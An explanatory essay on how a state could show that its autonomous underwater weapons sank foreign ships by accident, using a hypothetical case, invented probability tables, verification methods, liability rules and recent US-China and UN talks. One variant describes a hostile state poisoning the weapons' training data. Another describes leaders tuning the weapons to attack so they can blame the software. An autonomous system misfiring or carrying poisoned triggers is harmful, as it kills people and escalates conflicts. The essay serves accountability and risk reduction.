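International lawyers have considered a hypothetical case that shows how the premises could all hold at once. A coastal state deploys a fleet of armed underwater vehicles that stay at sea indefinitely and fire missiles at the source of any attack they detect. The vehicles have passed the navy's normal tests. Two foreign warships then sail through the state's waters in innocent passage, which international law allows for ships that do not threaten the coastal state. The vehicles mistake this for an imminent attack and sink both ships.

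The table follows the victim's government through the next few hours. Its details and probabilities are invented. The likelihood ratios compare an attack ordered by the coastal state's leaders with one they did not order.

| Time | What the victim learns | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Missiles from under the water have hit both ships | Starting estimate | 80% |
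| 1 hour | There are no other attacks, and the coastal state's bombers are still on the ground | 1/4 | 50% |
| 2 hours | The coastal state has said nothing | 2 | 67% |
| 3 hours | It puts its forces on alert | 2 | 80% |
| 5 hours | It says that its vehicles malfunctioned | 0.84 | 77% |
| 7 hours | Another missile sinks a rescue ship | 10 | 97% |

In the first minutes, the victim does not know whether the missiles came from an uncrewed vehicle or from a submarine, whose captain would probably have had orders. The strikes also look planned because they hit two ships at almost the same moment. The best evidence of an accident is the absence of further strikes over the next hour, because a state starting a war would probably have attacked more than two ships.

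The coastal state at first says nothing, because its vehicles are submerged and out of contact and its admirals are still trying to find out what happened. It also puts its forces on alert because it expects retaliation. Both steps are natural after an accident, but the victim considers them more likely after an attack, so they make it more suspicious. The coastal state's explanation at five hours does little to reduce that suspicion, since a government that had attacked on purpose would offer the same one.

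The sinking of the rescue ship matters most. The ship enters the same waters and sets off the same fault two hours after the coastal state blamed a malfunction. If the vehicles share a fault that nobody has fixed, a second sinking is about as likely after an accident as after an order to attack. The ratio of these two likelihoods should then be close to 1 instead of 10, and the estimate should stay near 77%, even though the second sinking looks to the victim like proof that the coastal state lied.

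That is still high enough for the victim to want to respond. Destroying the remaining vehicles might seem a restrained choice, because they are dangerous whether or not anyone ordered the attack. But the vehicles are designed to fire at the source of an attack, so any that survived the first shots would fire back without any further malfunction.

Two variants of the case are even harder to explain. In one, a hostile state secretly poisons the vehicles' training data so that they detect threats that are not there. The vehicles mistake a neighbouring country's cruise ship, carrying 1,000 passengers, for a warship about to attack, and fire at the ship and at one of that country's naval headquarters. For the leaders of the state that owns the vehicles, the attack is an accident, but the tampering that caused it was deliberate. They may not discover the tampering for months, and a government that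 had ordered such an attack could also claim that its data had been poisoned.

In the other variant, nothing malfunctions. Underwater vehicles from two states meet just outside one state's territorial waters. The coastal state's vehicles move closer and examine the others with active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound. The other state's vehicles jam the sonar, as they were trained to do. The coastal state's vehicles treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and the other state's vehicles sink them in self-defense. Nobody dies, which makes a war less likely. But if the two governments compared their records, both sets would be accurate, and one government would still point to the jamming as the first hostile act while the other pointed to the warning shots.

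## What would make an AI accident claim believable

If a government's AI weapon attacks a rival without orders, the government can copy the software, feed it the same sensor data and see what it does. It couldn't run that test on a human crew that made the same mistake. For example, nobody could rerun the few minutes in which the captain of the *Vincennes* decided to fire at Flight 655.

In the hypothetical case, a coastal state's underwater vehicles mistake two passing warships for attackers and sink them. The state that lost the warships wants to know whether anyone ordered the attack or built it into the software, and whether more missiles are coming.

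### Logs and replays

A decision log records what the sensors detected, how the software classified it, and any commands the vehicle received, with the time of each. An authentic log would show that the vehicles classified the ships as attackers and fired without a command. It might not show that, the week before, somebody had made the software more likely to fire.

The owner holds the log and could rewrite it. One protection is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. If the owner had regularly deposited hashes of its logs with a neutral body, the victim could check that the log it received was the original. But a hash cannot prove that the original log was accurate, and a submerged vehicle cannot deposit anything until it makes contact. The victim can also compare the log with its own records of where its ships were and what they transmitted.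 Both checks require the owner to share the log, which would reveal the vehicle's sensor range, patrol areas and rules for firing.

In a replay, engineers feed the recorded data to the version of the software that was on the vehicles and see whether it fires. The owner could substitute a doctored version, so the victim would want a hash of the software taken before the vehicles went to sea.

A genuine replay can show that the software would have fired without an order, but it would show the same thing if the government had trained the software to attack the victim's ships. Testers could check for such training by running the same scene with the government's own ships in place of the victim's. A faulty system would often fire on those ships too, whereas a government planning an attack would want its software to spare them.

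Some invented numbers show how much each test could reveal. Suppose a replay reproduces the attack 80% of the time after an accident, 5% of the time after a direct order, and 95% of the time if somebody built the attack into the software. Suppose also that software that fires in the replay has a 60% chance of firing on its owner's ships if nobody designed it to attack the victim, and a 5% chance if somebody did.

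| Explanation | Starting estimate | After the replay reproduces the attack | After the software also fires on the owner's ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 50% | 78% | 93% |
| Direct order | 40% | 4% | 5% |
| Attack built into the software | 10% | 18% | 2% |

The replay nearly rules out a direct order but makes the victim more suspicious of the people who designed the software. The test with the owner's ships removes most of that suspicion. An honest owner could still fail the test, because an innocent fault may affect only one navy's ships.

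A replay also exposes the most valuable secrets, since a rival that can run the software can search for ways to fool it. A neutral laboratory could run the tests and publish only the results. The owner might worry less after retiring the faulty version, although the replacement would probably share some of its weaknesses.

### Test results, withdrawal and payment

Test results from before the accident show what the navy knew, which can be awkward even for an honest navy. If the vehicles had mistaken passing ships for attackers in trials, the accident would be easy to believe, but the navy would have deployed a weapon it knew to be dangerous. Clean results would suggest that the navy was careful but make the fault harder to believe. The navy could also publish only the tests that suited it, and if it published every failure, rivals could learn how to cause them.

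A government may have few tests to publish. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Horowitz wrote with Paul Scharre, warns that states may cut testing short for fear that others will deploy first. It adds that users of complex autonomous systems may not understand what the systems will do in some situations. Even an honest government may therefore be unable to explain its own accident.

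Withdrawing the whole fleet, like any stand-down, suggests that no further attack is coming. It is also fairly good evidence of an accident, since an owner that thinks its vehicles are faulty has a selfish reason to recall them before they sink its own ships. An owner that blames the software but leaves the vehicles on patrol either does not believe its own explanation or is willing to risk another sinking. Underwater vehicles are harder for outsiders to count than drones parked on an airfield, which satellites can see, so the owner could secretly keep some at sea. A genuine withdrawal would reveal the fleet's size and leave the coast less protected.

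Paying compensation reveals almost no secrets and is hard to fake, but a government that attacked deliberately can also pay. A promise made before any accident might be more useful. If a state had agreed to pay for all the harm its autonomous weapons do, whatever the cause, it would have a stronger reason to test them properly.

### The machine as an excuse

A government that attacks on purpose may find it safer to blame a machine than an officer, because an officer can contradict the official story to defend their career. The Indian wing commander dismissed over the BrahMos launch, for example, could have done so in court.

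The government might not need to forge anything. It could set its vehicles to treat ships as hostile on weak evidence, send them where a rival's ships often pass, and wait. If each encounter had a 5% chance of leading to an attack, the chance of at least one attack in 40 encounters would be 87%. Nobody would have ordered the attack, and the logs and the replay would correctly show that the software chose the target, but it would not be an accident, because the leaders wanted it to happen. The best evidence against them would be a record of who changed the settings, when they did it, and whether the navy used the same settings elsewhere.

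When governments get away with blaming deliberate attacks on software, honest claims of an accident become less believable. Suppose 80 of 100 incidents are accidents and 20 are deliberate attacks, and the governments responsible blame the software every time. The claim is then true in 80% of cases. If the excuse works so well that the number of deliberate attacks doubles to 40, the claim is true in only 80 of 120 cases, or 67%, although honest governments have not changed their behaviour.

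Forgiving real accidents also creates what economists call moral hazard, where people take more risks because others will suffer the consequences. A navy that expects rivals to excuse its software's mistakes has less reason to prevent them. Victims could respond by insisting on full payment, open records and a withdrawal before they accept any claim of an accident. But honest governments would have to meet these demands too, and some would rather deny that the weapon was theirs.

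### Strict liability or a reasonable mistake

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The coastal state's vehicles fired in self-defence against an attack that was not happening. Under strict liability, the state broke the law however careful it had been, while the alternative would excuse a mistake that was honest and objectively reasonable.

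The Charter's wording can support strict liability, but states' statements indicate that a mistake may be a defence. After the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, the United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible for using force in the mistaken belief that an attack was under way. Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Argentina and Brazil seemed to agree. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts this defence for on-the-spot reactions that leave no time to deliberate. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations, judges a decision to use force in self-defence by the information available when the state made it.

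Nobody makes that decision when an autonomous weapon fires, so a court would have to judge the people who built, tested and deployed it. Reasonable care would probably include training the system on enough good data, testing it under realistic conditions, and reviewing whether the weapon could comply with the laws of war. The tests should allow for encounters with other states' autonomous systems. Some lawyers would also require very high reliability, attempts by friendly hackers to break in, and trials against an opposing AI system. States that think reasonable care does not require those extra checks could adopt them under a stricter standard of "abundance of caution".

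There is no agreed threshold for sufficient reliability, and little is publicly known about what states demand. Even if a vehicle wrongly attacked in only one encounter out of 10,000, a fleet with 5,000 encounters a year would have a 39% chance of at least one wrongful attack each year.

The coastal state would probably fail the stricter standard, because thorough trials should have revealed that its vehicles mistook innocent passage for an attack. It might succeed under the ordinary standard, but arguably it should have to prove it had been careful. Even then it might owe compensation, although lawyers disagree. If a hostile state had poisoned the training data, the coastal state could plead *force majeure*, meaning an unforeseen event beyond its control. That plea would be weak if ordinary security or testing would have caught the poisoning. It would also be weak if two states' vehicles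 had provoked each other into firing, because states can now foresee such encounters.

If governments agreed in advance on what the owner of an AI system must disclose after an accident, and how quickly, a victim might be less likely to retaliate. The law allows force in self-defence only when it is necessary, and a victim that believes the attack was a mistake and is over has no need to strike back. The victim's leaders could publicly demand the agreed disclosure instead of improvising a response. The owner would also have a reason to keep good records.

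Even with an agreed standard, states could still dispute facts such as what the crew of the *Vincennes* knew. Strict liability spares the victim from arguing about carelessness, but it gives the attacker more to lose by confessing. A reasonable-mistake rule makes confessing safer, but it also gives a guilty government a better excuse. States could combine the two by requiring payment for every wrongful attack and treating only careless or deliberate ones as violations.

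### Incident agreements for autonomous systems

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement does not fully cover uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* points out that this would have violated the agreement if the drone had been a crewed aircraft.

Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 agreement. It would give states a forum for sharing information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning, and it could build on existing American and Chinese talks about maritime incidents. It could also require underwater vehicles to keep their distance and avoid using active sonar on each other, which would make two fleets less likely to escalate from sonar to jamming, warning shots and then missiles. Russia Matters' *Ground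 Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that now is a good time to act because AI is already useful to armed forces but the design of future systems can still be influenced.

Until recently, few people had worked on the details. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether the agreement was feasible. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that a participant in an expert workshop thought more hours had gone into the subject that day than on all previous days combined. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) examines similar measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific, and notes that even adversaries agreed on rules during earlier periods of tension and military innovation.

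The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has studied confidence-building measures for AI more broadly, meaning agreed practices, such as notifications or hotlines, that are meant to reduce the chance that rivals misread each other. UNIDIR (2023) considers a blanket ban on AI unrealistic, so it recommends measures to reduce the risks. Puscas's *AI and International Security* maps the risks that such measures might address, including malfunctions that lead states to miscalculate and escalate. The report leaves the choice of measures to later discussions among states and others.

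Software is harder to verify than missiles or ships. Outsiders often can't tell whether a drone is choosing its own actions, and an update can change its behaviour overnight without changing its appearance. Secrecy makes states reluctant to share the information that would help. Scenario exercises described by War on the Rocks also suggest that confidence-building measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, when states need them most. Records deposited beforehand would still exist, but a frightened government might not wait for anyone to examine them.

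### Official talks in late 2026

On 19 November 2026, President Xi Jinping told President Trump that their countries should work together to always keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That goal is broader than the two countries' 2024 commitment on nuclear launch decisions but much vaguer, and it provides no way to explain an accident.

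At their leaders' summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that China also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

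Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reports a November speech in which Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that the US-China AI dialogue was partly meant to prevent misunderstandings, and that the channel should let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. It is also unclear whether a misfiring weapon would count as an AI incident or belong to the military talks. If officials have to settle that during an emergency, they will lose time. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for that month.

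Wider agreements are mostly voluntary. Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which Horowitz sees as a start toward shared norms. UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop new rules within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the deal did not settle whether the rules would be binding. Because all 128 parties to the weapons convention must agree, some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to negotiate outside it.
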